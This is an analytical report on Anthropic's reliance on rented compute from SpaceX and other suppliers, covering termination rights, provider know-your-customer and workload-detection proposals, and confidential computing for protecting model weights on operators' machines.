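If Anthropic lost rented capacity, time would probably be a bigger obstacle to replacing it than money. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share offering in November raised about $81 billion more. But a supplier with a 90-day notice period can leave much faster than anyone can build a large data centre, and other developers compete for any capacity that is already running.

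Rijo reports that Anthropic's third-quarter accounts show $5.0 billion of compute obtained under short-term commitments. Much of this may be capacity rented from SpaceX, whose "Customer B", reportedly Anthropic, paid it about $5.0 billion that quarter. The SpaceX contracts were cancellable at 90 days' notice, so Anthropic may well have classed them as short-term. If the two sums are largely the same money, the accounts provide no evidence that Anthropic can find another large supply at short notice. If they are separate, Anthropic did find $5.0 billion of short-term capacity elsewhere, but that is just over half of SpaceX's full rate, which will be $9.3 billion a quarter.

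Anthropic could limit the damage by moving work between suppliers. Most of its compute spending goes to training, research and internal use, so if it lost a third of its capacity, it could move customers onto the remaining machines and do less research. Customers might see little change, especially if Anthropic used the notice period to prepare, but its next models would probably arrive later. SpaceX's threat is therefore mainly to slow Anthropic down, since SpaceX could not shut down Claude by closing its own sites.

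Anthropic's dependence on SpaceX should lessen as other suppliers deliver. Microsoft's contract began in November, and Anthropic expects more TPUs through Broadcom and its first AMD chips in 2027. If this capacity arrives on time and demand does not use it all, Anthropic may need SpaceX much less by mid-2027.

### Whether SpaceX may lawfully end the supply

SpaceX may end the agreements on 90 days' notice once their initial periods are over. The published terms do not require a reason, so SpaceX could end them because Musk believed that Claude was harming humanity, or because it wanted the chips for Grok. The earliest end dates are in April and June 2027.

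SpaceX also told investors that the deal's structure permits "reallocation of that capacity for our own internal initiatives if needed in the future". This probably describes what SpaceX can do after giving notice, because the sentence follows the termination terms and refers to no separate right. It could also mean that SpaceX may take back some chips during the contract. According to the same passage, Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data, so taking back the machines would not give SpaceX any claim to Claude.

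No published term supports the broader right Musk claimed. SpaceX's summary of the agreements does not mention harm to humanity, and the accounts of Anthropic's prospectus describe only a right to cancel on notice. When Musk made the statement in May, SpaceX could not have ended the supply without cause under the published terms, because the contract had an initial three-month period. The full contracts could still contain acceptable-use rules that would let SpaceX suspend service sooner.

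Cloud companies have used rules of this kind before. In January 2021 Amazon suspended the social network Parler about a day after warning it, saying Parler had broken its terms by failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, and a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler had an ordinary cloud agreement, and Anthropic, a much larger customer, may have negotiated stronger protection. But the case shows that a cloud customer can lose its service long before any notice period for cancellation ends, so "non-cancelable" in the table does not guarantee that Google, Amazon or Microsoft will never suspend Anthropic's service.

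A right that takes 90 days to use would be of little help in an emergency. If Claude were carrying out a serious cyberattack from Colossus 1, SpaceX would want to stop it within minutes. It could switch off the machines, whatever the contract said, and then argue in court that the danger justified it. Anthropic could sue, but a judgment months later would not restore the lost service. SpaceX therefore has more power in practice than its published rights give it, although using that power without good cause would carry considerable legal and commercial risk.

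### Whether SpaceX wants more than the rent

SpaceX competes with Anthropic through Grok, so it could gain from withdrawing capacity even if nobody else wanted to rent it. It could use the chips to train its own models while Anthropic lost research time. If SpaceX ended the contracts and cited a danger to humanity, outsiders would find that claim hard to judge because the decision would also help SpaceX's own products.

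Musk's attacks on Anthropic in February did not prevent a profitable deal in May, which suggests that commercial motives mattered more to him at that point, though they may not always.

Anthropic's rent gives SpaceX a strong reason to keep it as a tenant. At the full rate, the rent would make up nearly half of SpaceX's revenue if the company's other revenue stayed at its third-quarter level. Google's payments would lower that share to a little over 40%. In June, Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) warned that SpaceX's AI business would have only about $3 billion of annual revenue without Anthropic. Other customers have since joined, but suddenly losing Anthropic's rent would still alarm SpaceX's shareholders.

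How much this restrains SpaceX depends on the rental market. While chips are scarce, SpaceX could replace Anthropic with other tenants and lose only a few months of rent. Finding new tenants would also be easier for SpaceX than for the owners of Anthropic's TPUs. According to UA.News, Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA says TPUs are harder to lease again than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer customers can use them. If rents fell, SpaceX would need Anthropic more, but Anthropic would also find it easier to leave.

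Anthropic and SpaceX signed further agreements through October that more than doubled the full monthly payment they had agreed in May. Infobae (2026) reported that an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts circulated on X on 11 November. According to the summary, the SpaceX contract would not continue beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Neither company has announced a cancellation.

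The evidence supports a limited version of the private regulator argument. SpaceX has motives beyond the rent and will soon have a right to cancel, so it can put real pressure on Anthropic. But if it cancelled, it would lose a large part of its revenue, and Anthropic could keep serving many of its customers from elsewhere. The argument is weaker for Anthropic's other suppliers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, but they have long contracts and large minimum payments to lose. The companies that finance Anthropic's TPUs care mainly about the rent and cannot cancel unless Anthropic defaults.

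### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic and supplied it for years. By October 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google about $3 billion, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). Among other suppliers, Nvidia committed $10 billion in November 2025, and AMD may buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic installs AMD's chips. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the partners in a $26 billion private sale of shares planned alongside the public offering in November 2026.

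Critics call these arrangements circular because a supplier's investment can return to it as payment for chips or cloud services. The arrangements also give the supplier mixed incentives. If Anthropic ran short of compute, Google might benefit as a competitor but would lose money as a shareholder and compute provider. CNA reports that Anthropic told investors that the incentives of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

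Google and Amazon have little voting influence over Anthropic. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* explains that the shares they receive carry no votes while they hold them. The founders together have 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Any leverage that Google and Amazon have over Anthropic therefore comes mainly from supplying its computing capacity and selling Claude to their own customers.

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. Its staff published the results in the January 2025 report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

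The FTC staff found that the cloud companies had received more than shares. Some had rights to part of the developer's revenue, to be consulted on certain decisions or to limit its work with other suppliers. The developers also had to spend a large part of the money they received on their investor's cloud services. The staff raised three concerns about competition:

- The partnerships could make it harder for other developers to obtain chips and skilled engineers.
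- They could make it expensive for a developer to change suppliers.
- They could give a cloud company sensitive technical and business information about a rival.

Anthropic has gained many more suppliers since then and can run Claude on four companies' chips, so moving work is technically easier. But its take-or-pay minimums grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $266 billion six months later. If it moves a task from Amazon to Google, it still owes Amazon for the machines it stopped using.

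The FTC report was a study, so it did not find that any company had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman a few days later, dissented from part of it. The FTC has continued a broader antitrust investigation of Microsoft that includes its cloud and AI businesses. In March 2025 the US Justice Department, which had won a case against Google over internet search, dropped its proposal to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic. It asked instead for advance notice of future investments.

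Britain's competition authority decided in November 2024 that Google's partnership with Anthropic had not given Google material influence over the company, so it could not investigate the deal as a merger. In March 2025 it declined to open a full merger investigation into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Neither decision changed who could end a developer's supply of compute.

SpaceX's deal with Anthropic is unlike the partnerships that the FTC staff studied. The published terms include no investment in Anthropic and no limit on Anthropic's other suppliers, and Anthropic can leave at short notice. The deal looks fairly harmless by the usual signs that a cloud partnership harms competition, but it gives SpaceX, a direct rival, the earliest right to withdraw a large part of Anthropic's capacity.

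## Whether compute providers can and should check what customers do

Musk said that SpaceX could reclaim its compute from a company whose AI harms humanity. To judge whether Anthropic's AI does so, SpaceX would have to know what Anthropic does on the machines. A compute provider normally knows who its customer is, how many chips the customer has and how much electricity they draw, but it does not normally see the models, the training data or the users' requests.

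Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that this limited information is still enough for providers to help governments enforce rules on AI. They propose four roles:

- As securers, providers protect models and data from theft, for instance with guards, access controls and network defences.
- As record keepers, they store information on who used which chips and for how long. Investigators could use it to trace a model after an accident.
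- As verifiers, they check who their customers are and whether customers' reports match the provider's own data.
- As enforcers, they limit or end a customer's access if it breaks the rules.

Governments already use private companies in this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some, and banks report suspicious transactions. Under the proposal, AI developers would keep their own duties, and providers would check on the developers. If a developer reported that it had trained several small models instead of one large one, its provider could compare that report with how the developer had used the machines.

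The proposal depends on the technical claim that providers can tell, mostly from data they already hold, what type of work a customer is doing, such as training or inference, and how much compute it uses. Heim and colleagues support this claim with providers' published policies, earlier research and interviews with six commercial providers.

### Know-your-customer checks

The identity check came from an earlier proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), which recommended that the United States copy a duty it places on banks. A provider would confirm a large customer's legal identity, directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately control the company or own at least a quarter of it). The provider would also ask what the compute was for and whether the customer planned to sublet it.

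The duty would begin at a threshold of total operations, which Egan and Heim suggested initially setting near the amount used to train GPT-4. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can use a customer's bill to calculate the maximum number of operations the customer could have run, without looking at the customer's data. They would watch customers approaching the threshold and complete the checks before a customer crossed it. They would also report customers that matched a government list of warning signs, such as unclear funding or a request for far more compute than the leading models need.

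For Anthropic and SpaceX, the identity check would add almost nothing, because everyone knows who the tenant is. Egan and Heim concede that providers would find it difficult to verify a customer's stated purpose, since both training and inference can need a great deal of compute.

The case for making providers check their customers holds only if a few companies run most of the large clusters, those companies can recognise a large training run, their reports reach someone able to act, and the public gains more from the checks than it loses in privacy and trade.

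### How many providers a regulator would have to deal with

Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model. Most providers serve several developers, so a regulator could cover much of the industry through a few companies.

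The length of the list depends on what size of run matters. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Executive Order 14110. Their estimate is cautious, since about 38,000 would be enough at 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and the 34% utilisation they assume. By the end of 2025 the world had at least 12 million H100-equivalents in operation, enough for more than 300 clusters of 38,000. They are not actually divided that way, but neoclouds such as Nscale and Lambda now sign contracts that must cover many more than 38,000.

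Egan and Heim recommend that the government revise the threshold regularly. Raising it along with the size of the largest runs would keep the number of affected providers small. But they point out that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. A single threshold could not satisfy both aims.

Some critics doubt that checks at a few large providers will work for long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Mueller's sceptical position as the strongest, which is that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would take an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general. If training spread across ordinary machines, checks at a few large providers would miss it. For now, the evidence favours provider checks, because at recent growth rates internet-based training will take years to catch up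 with the largest runs. The checks can probably cover those runs until then, but a law written today could easily remain in force after that.

### What a provider's records reveal

Billing records list the type and number of chips a customer rents and the hours it has them. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours and by the speed of each chip gives what Heim and colleagues call a theoretical compute budget, the most computation the customer could have done. A customer would find it hard to falsify this number, because the provider allocated the machines. The customer's order also specifies the network connecting the chips, and tens of thousands of chips on a fast network suggest training. But a cluster built for training can also run inference, so the order alone can't confirm that the customer is training a model.

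Power data give a better indication of whether a customer is training a model or running inference. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, while inference's power use varies irregularly. The chips in a training run also speed up and slow down together, because they all calculate and then all exchange gradients. Cloud companies allow for this when planning their power supply. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres which found that operators could safely oversubscribe the power supply by about 21% for inference but only about 3% for training, because training servers' peaks coincide.

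Network records show which chips are working together. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a project with engineers from Huawei Cloud, used records from network switches, which list the time, size, source and destination of each transfer but not its content. Chips in a training job exchange data only with others in the same job, so the project's software grouped chips that communicated, then merged groups that occupied exactly the same servers. From one minute of records, it found 19 training jobs on 2,880 GPUs, and the teams running the jobs confirmed the result. The platform hosted only training, so the test did not show whether the software would mistake inference for training.

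Counters on the chips record how busy each part is. Providers can use these utilisation data, which some already collect, to estimate how many operations a customer actually performed instead of relying on the theoretical maximum. But the data may not show what the customer was running. *OmniPilot* (2026) reports on records of 500,000 jobs from a shared research cluster. The records included utilisation, but not which model was running or how many requests it handled, and the researchers could identify only 903 jobs as resembling a common program for serving language models.

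Other signals are less useful or not yet available. Developers often use less precise numbers for inference, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this an unreliable way to distinguish it from training, because some large training runs use them too. Changes to the weights in memory would be better evidence of training, since inference doesn't change them. The same report estimates that a method for monitoring these changes would take up to three years to develop.

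None of these records would let SpaceX judge whether Claude was harming anyone. They could show that Anthropic was running 200,000 chips at high utilisation, and perhaps that some of them were training a model, but they would look much the same whether Claude was correcting spreadsheets or planning a cyberattack. Heim and colleagues accept that a provider cannot verify such details without seeing the customer's code or data, and they think it should not look at either. Confidential computing, which uses security features in the chips, may eventually let a customer prove selected facts without revealing the rest.

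### How accurately tests have recognised training

When Heim and colleagues wrote, the best evidence came from studies of research computing. One set of classifiers, trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs, told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator. They also noted that researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware.

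Three tests in 2026 directly examined whether training can be distinguished from other work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings from Nvidia GPUs' built-in sensors, including power, temperature and memory use. Collecting these readings does not slow the chip or expose the customer's code. However, the operator's own software collects them, so an outside regulator would have to trust the operator.

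Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by clamping a current probe, which an auditor could own, around a GPU's power cables. Training stood out most clearly when the chip updated the model's weights, because that step depends more on memory speed than on calculation and so draws current in a different pattern.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied how to detect training from a power meter that covers a whole site. Each training step has a busy phase and a quieter one, and in their simulation the cycle repeats about once a second. Heat or a slow chip can change the pace, so a search for one fixed frequency may lose the signal. Their method, adapted from sonar, tracks the most likely path of the frequency as it drifts.

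| Test | Data | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in sensors, read once a second | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, with at most eight GPUs in a run | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% of other work wrongly labelled as training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe, 10 million readings a second | 930 five-second recordings of one H200, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and non-AI work |
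| Kimpson and colleagues | Site power meter, at least two readings a second | Simulated five-minute recordings of a data centre | At least 96% of training runs detected, with 1% false alarms |

These results apply to customers that are not trying to deceive anyone. All three teams found that some disguised work was harder to recognise.

Even with honest customers, a small error rate can produce many false reports. Suppose a provider used Rahman and Tajdari's classifier on 1,000 jobs, of which 10 were training. The classifier would probably find all 10 but also flag about 30 others, so three out of four reports would be wrong. A site meter with a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute recording would give about three false alarms a day at a site that never trained a model. Regulators could reduce these errors by combining recordings over a day and checking only customers with enough chips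 to reach the threshold.

Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms to avoid missing a run, while a provider would want fewer so that it doesn't accuse legitimate customers. A law that let providers decide how many false alarms to accept would probably catch fewer secret runs than lawmakers expected.

The larger gap in the evidence is scale. Neither of the two tests on real chips used more than eight GPUs at once, while Colossus 1 has about 230,000. The site-level test used simulated power data, and Kimpson and colleagues note that their meter detects a regular cycle rather than training, so other work with a similar cycle would also trigger it. Jiang and colleagues used thousands of GPUs in a real data centre but studied only training.

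Heim and colleagues suggest that the customer first declare what it will use the cluster for. The provider then compares the declaration with its automatic classification of the workload, and investigates if the two disagree or the classifier is unsure. If the classifier made an error, the provider would question the customer before accusing it of anything. With that safeguard, providers could probably recognise a large conventional training run, which occupies thousands of chips in a regular pattern for weeks.

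### Where training and inference overlap

Reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model on the best of its own answers, is harder to classify because it combines inference, which produces the answers, with training, which adjusts the weights.

The rule of thumb for training compute shows how large the inference part can be. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to run the text through the model and four to calculate how to change the weights. Writing a token takes only the first two. If a developer trains on every token the model writes, writing accounts for two of every eight operations, or 25%. If it trains on only one token in four, writing accounts for eight of every fourteen, or 57%.

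A reporting rule would have to specify whether to count the operations used to generate answers during reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's initial training and another 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, in which it trains on one in four of the tokens the model generates. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, above the threshold of 10²⁶ in Executive Order 14110. Without the operations used to generate answers, the total is about 9.7 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold.

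The provider may also see only one part of the process. Developers can generate the answers on one group of chips and update the model on another. A provider that hosted only the first group would correctly classify the work as inference, even though it contributed to training. Likewise, Anthropic's statement that it would use Colossus for inference would be accurate even if some of the answers Claude generated there were later used for training.

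Inference can also matter in itself. Egan and Heim left it out of their scheme, but Heim and colleagues observe that the compute used for inference reflects how many copies of a model are running and how fast. A developer that runs a capable model on ten times as many chips can do ten times as much with it, whether helpful or harmful, without any new training. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that many small deployments together may use as much compute as one very large one, even if each is too small to attract attention.

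Regulators could avoid having to classify workloads by counting all the compute a customer uses. No single training run by that customer could have used more than this total. But the count would also include companies that never train a model and use a lot of compute only because they have many users. The total would therefore help regulators decide which companies to ask about training, though they would still have to rely on the developers for the answer.

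### Who would act on a report

In the United States, a provider that notices an unexpected training run currently has no general duty to tell anyone. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that the law does not require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities or share what they know with officials. CNAS considers providers' informal knowledge of their customers a poor substitute for a formal system.

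A legal duty would not be enough without enforcement, as the history of banking shows. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and banks largely ignored them. Reports increased sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Egan and Heim therefore want a unit in the Department of Commerce with the staff to run and enforce a scheme for compute.

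Providers could act without the government by writing rules on AI into their terms of service. That would make every provider a private regulator of the kind Musk described, with its own definition of harm. Enforcement would also be imprecise. Heim and colleagues find that providers can easily cut off a customer's account but cannot single out one model without seeing the customer's code or data. SpaceX could shut down everything Anthropic runs at Colossus, but it would probably need Anthropic's help to stop only one version of Claude.

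A government could take a milder step, such as forbidding a provider to supply compute above the threshold until the customer shows that it has notified the authorities. Heim and colleagues suggest combining such powers with a right of appeal. No US authority now has these powers over domestic developers, so this part of the case is weaker than the technical part. Even without these powers, good records would have some value, because investigators with a court order could use them after an accident.

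### What the checks would cost

Checking customers is expensive in banking. Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion to prevent financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Compute providers would probably spend far less, because banks have to check millions of customers and only a few companies rent clusters large enough to train a frontier model. Those companies also pay enough that the cost of a check is trivial. But smaller providers would find it harder to build the necessary systems, which could strengthen the hyperscalers.

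The loss of confidentiality is a more serious drawback. The data that Heim and colleagues would use can reveal trade secrets, although they describe it as non-confidential. Jiang and colleagues used only transfer times and sizes to work out how each customer had divided its model among the chips. They write that customers usually keep such details from the platform for privacy. They also reconstructed the timing of training steps to within 0.3%.

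Providers collected such data to find faults that slowed customers' training, so they have reasons to collect it even if no regulator asks. The additional loss of privacy would come mainly from keeping the data longer and sharing it. Heim and colleagues would limit that loss by having providers report only reasonable suspicions and withhold the details unless an investigation required them.

Strict checks in one country could also drive customers to providers in another. Foreign companies may fear that a provider will pass their information to its government. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used intelligence law to access at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. When customers leave, the government also loses the ability to monitor them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes this loss of oversight as one argument against restricting Chinese companies' use of American cloud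 services. International standards would reduce the problem, but rival governments would have to agree on them.

The benefit of checks depends on the customer. Identity checks could alert a government when an unknown company suddenly rents 40,000 chips. For Anthropic or OpenAI, they would mainly let the government verify what the company already reports. In either case, identity checks and basic records for the largest customers seem worth their modest cost. Continuous classification with automatic reports is harder to justify until someone has measured its errors on large commercial clusters.

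### One tenant at a whole site

SpaceX can easily tell which customer is responsible for the load at Colossus 1, because Anthropic is the only one. Billing data are still nearly useless there, because a regulator could learn from them only that Anthropic could train a very large model, which is already obvious. On the assumptions used earlier, the site could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, 30 times the threshold in Executive Order 14110.

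A regulator would need to know how Anthropic divides the site between training and inference, and a meter on the site's power supply might not be enough to show this. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data centre in which one job took 90% of the AI power, so their results do not cover a site used mostly to serve subscribers and partly to train a smaller model.

Network records should work better because they can be used to distinguish one job from another. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic include networking, and Heim and colleagues explain that a provider keeps control of the network even when the customer runs all the software on the servers. If Anthropic declared that it used Colossus 1 only for inference, but the switches recorded 50,000 chips exchanging data in step for a month, SpaceX would have good reason to ask why. The published terms do not specify whether SpaceX may analyse its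 tenant's traffic for this purpose.

Use is harder to check at the sites in the Anthropic Direct programme, where Anthropic leases the chips itself. If it also manages the network, the landlord may have little except power data. Heim and colleagues would treat a company that runs its own compute as a provider, so that it could not avoid the rules by calling its use internal. Anthropic would then be reporting on itself, and a regulator would need its own meter or inspectors to check the report.

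### A developer with nine suppliers

Anthropic has at least nine suppliers. AMD and Broadcom supply chips, while Amazon, Fluidstack, Google, Lambda, Microsoft, Nscale and SpaceX provide or help run computing capacity. Each of these seven may know a lot about its own share, but none can see Anthropic's total capacity.

A conventional training run needs one large block of chips, so one supplier would normally host most of it. But a model's total computation can still be split among suppliers if Anthropic trains the model with one and improves it with another. If Anthropic used 7 × 10²⁵ operations at Amazon, 4 × 10²⁵ at Google and 1 × 10²⁵ at SpaceX for the same model, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶, but none of the three would have hosted as many as 10²⁶.

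Heim and colleagues expect this problem to shrink as models grow. Each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would have to split the next one among more than ten providers to keep each below the threshold. With seven providers and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, at least one provider must reach the threshold if the total is 7 × 10²⁶ or more. A smaller total can be split so that all seven stay below it, and Grok 4 took only about 5 × 10²⁶. The argument therefore holds only if the threshold rises with the size of the largest models.

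*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) judges that a training run divided among several providers will be hard to detect unless the providers share information. Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. Seferis and Fist propose that providers report large jobs to a central body, identifying each customer by number instead of name. The body could add the reports together without the providers learning about each other's business.

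Even a central body would know only each customer's total compute. Anthropic trains many models and runs many experiments, so ten jobs at seven suppliers could belong to one model or to ten. Anthropic knows which jobs belong to which model because its own software assigns the work. It may be most practical for the developer to report each model's total, broken down by supplier, and for the central body to compare each entry with that supplier's records. Suppliers would then confirm amounts of compute, which they can measure, without having to guess what the work was for.

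### A provider that competes with its customer

Heim and colleagues worry most about providers that are too close to their customers. A provider that belongs to the same company as the developer, or has invested in it, may profit from a false report, as may the developer. Amazon and Google hold shares in Anthropic and earn money from the computing it buys, so neither would gain financially by reporting a violation that stopped Anthropic's work. Heim and colleagues suggest rewards or protection for whistleblowers, licences for providers, direct inspections and, if necessary, limits on partnerships between providers and developers.

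SpaceX has no known stake in Anthropic and competes with it through Grok, so it would have little reason to conceal a violation but might exaggerate one. A false alarm could delay a new Claude model, and SpaceX could cite it as grounds for taking back the chips. Even accurate monitoring would help a competitor. SpaceX could use network and power data to infer when Anthropic had begun a large training run, how many chips the run used and roughly when it finished, months before the public heard of the model.

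These risks are a reason to give a provider like SpaceX a narrower role. It could keep records and answer specific questions from a regulator, and the regulator would decide whether Anthropic had broken a rule. A law could also bar SpaceX's Grok engineers from seeing the data, but outsiders would have difficulty checking that the company obeyed.

A regulator could also take its own measurements. The electrical current probe that Gargiulo and Kulp tested would need access to individual GPUs and probably a continuous presence on site, which would be costly across 230,000 chips. A meter on the site's power supply would be much simpler to install and protect, and it would give the regulator evidence that neither company controlled. SpaceX would still know how much power its tenant was using, because it runs the site.

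## Protecting a model on someone else's machines

SpaceX can measure how much power Anthropic's work draws. Its staff might also be able to read Claude's weights or a subscriber's questions, depending on who controls the software on each server and whether the chips' security features are on. Anthropic has good reason to care, because the company renting it the servers also sells a rival model.

### What a tenant entrusts to the operator

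*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, distinguishes between the model owner, the data owner and the service provider. At Colossus, these are Anthropic, its customers and SpaceX. The chips must handle the weights, the question and the answer in readable form, because methods of calculating on encrypted data are, according to the guide, too immature for models of this size. Anyone with full control of a server can therefore read whatever it is processing, unless the hardware prevents it.

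The largest models have up to a few trillion weights. At one byte each, a trillion weights take a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. A developer cannot recall a copy once someone has it. Customers' data includes whatever people type or upload, such as a company's source code or a patient's records. Anthropic can promise to keep this data confidential at a rented site only if the operator cannot read it.

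A tenant may also bring its research to the site. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is harder to lock away than a file of weights, because it is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories, and a short conversation can reveal some of it. A developer that trains on rented machines puts its training code and experimental results there, while one that only serves customers exposes much less of its research. If Anthropic uses Colossus only for inference, it entrusts SpaceX with finished models but few clues about how it made them.

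### Where the operator has access

The operator's staff can enter the building, disconnect machines and replace failed parts. They also maintain the firmware, the software built into the hardware, which starts before anything the tenant installs. Most large servers contain a second, smaller computer, the baseboard management controller, with its own network connection. Technicians use it to update firmware, control power and see the server's screen remotely. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes this access as extending to everything in the server.

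Above the firmware, a cloud company usually runs a hypervisor, a program that divides a server into virtual machines and gives each customer one or more. It also has a control plane, the administrative tools for starting, stopping, copying or reconfiguring those machines. Staff who are barred from logging in to a customer's virtual machine may still have these tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite Amazon's Nitro System as a design meant to prevent all access by the cloud company's staff. Amazon guarantees this in its service terms, and an outside firm has checked the design.

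On "bare metal", the customer gets the whole server with no hypervisor underneath. Lambda gives these customers direct access to the processor, memory, GPUs and disks, but keeps control of a separate network processor in each server. Operators still prepare the machines before handing them over, and Nvidia supplies software that automates this work, from detecting new hardware to producing a server ready for a tenant.

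| Layer | Managed cloud | Bare machines | Site under the tenant's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and repairs | Provider | Provider | Landlord or contractor |
| Firmware and remote management | Provider | Mostly the provider | Depends on the contract |
| Network | Provider | Provider | Tenant, if it manages the network |
| Hypervisor or host system | Provider | Tenant | Tenant |
| Software that runs the model | Provider or tenant | Tenant | Tenant |

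Colossus belongs in one of the first two columns because SpaceX sells Anthropic a cloud service, but the published terms do not show which. The Anthropic Direct sites are closer to the last column, though someone else's technicians may still handle the machines there.

### Confidential computing, step by step

Companies have long encrypted stored files and data travelling over networks. Confidential computing also protects data while it is being processed, by keeping it in an isolated part of the hardware called a trusted execution environment. CPUs had this feature first. Nvidia added it to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025).

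Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* and Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how the usual version works:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private signing key into each GPU. The key never leaves the chip, so its signature identifies a genuine one.
2. At start-up, the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The server's main processor creates a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the operator's hypervisor does not have.
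3. The driver in the virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU agree on a temporary key. They use it to encrypt the data that passes between them.
4. The processor and the GPU produce signed reports containing fingerprints of the firmware and software they have loaded. A checking service compares the fingerprints with those of approved versions. This step is called attestation.
5. If everything matches, the tenant's key store releases the key that decrypts the weights. If something differs, it withholds the key, and the operator has only an encrypted file.
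6. When the virtual machine closes or the GPU resets, the hardware destroys the temporary keys.

The GPU still decrypts the weights to use them, but it holds them in memory that software outside the protected environment cannot read. Most important, the tenant needs to check the server before sending the weights, because otherwise it would learn of a problem only after the server had them.

Nvidia's documentation also covers a version for AI laboratories that control a whole server. This version has no hypervisor to exclude from the trusted boundary, so the tenant checks the complete host system instead. The tenant has to trust its own host software and administrators, but not the server's owner.

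### What remains exposed

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the system addresses basic physical attacks, but not sophisticated ones or denial of service. An operator can still cut the power or the network connection, so confidential computing does not limit SpaceX's ability to withdraw its capacity. It only ensures that SpaceX would not gain a readable copy of Claude by doing so.

Attestation establishes which program is running, but it cannot show that the program is safe. If approved software writes customers' questions to an unprotected log, the questions will leak even though the attestation reports match the approved version. Someone therefore has to examine the software before approving it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that a careless backup of the weights elsewhere would defeat these protections. The tenant also has to trust the chip makers, whose keys sign the reports. If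 it uses Nvidia's service to check the reports, it has to trust Nvidia for that as well.

### Support and cost on recent chips

Hopper and Blackwell GPUs support confidential computing for one GPU or for up to eight in a server. In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, the direct links between GPUs stay unencrypted, and in August 2025 Nvidia supported this mode only in one type of air-cooled server. Blackwell encrypts those links. Nvidia (2026) says its newest platform, Vera Rubin, protects a whole rack of 72 GPUs. According to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*, Amazon and Google Cloud already use Vera Rubin systems in production, and Nvidia makes more than 1,000 racks a month.

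Support for the large Blackwell racks has lagged. In October 2026 Super Protocol, which sells confidential computing services, still listed the GB200 and GB300 racks as "expected". elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* found in spring 2026 that Google's TPUs lacked confidential computing. A provider can instead attach an unprotected AI chip to a protected environment on the main processor, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe, but the isolation then depends more on the rest of the server.

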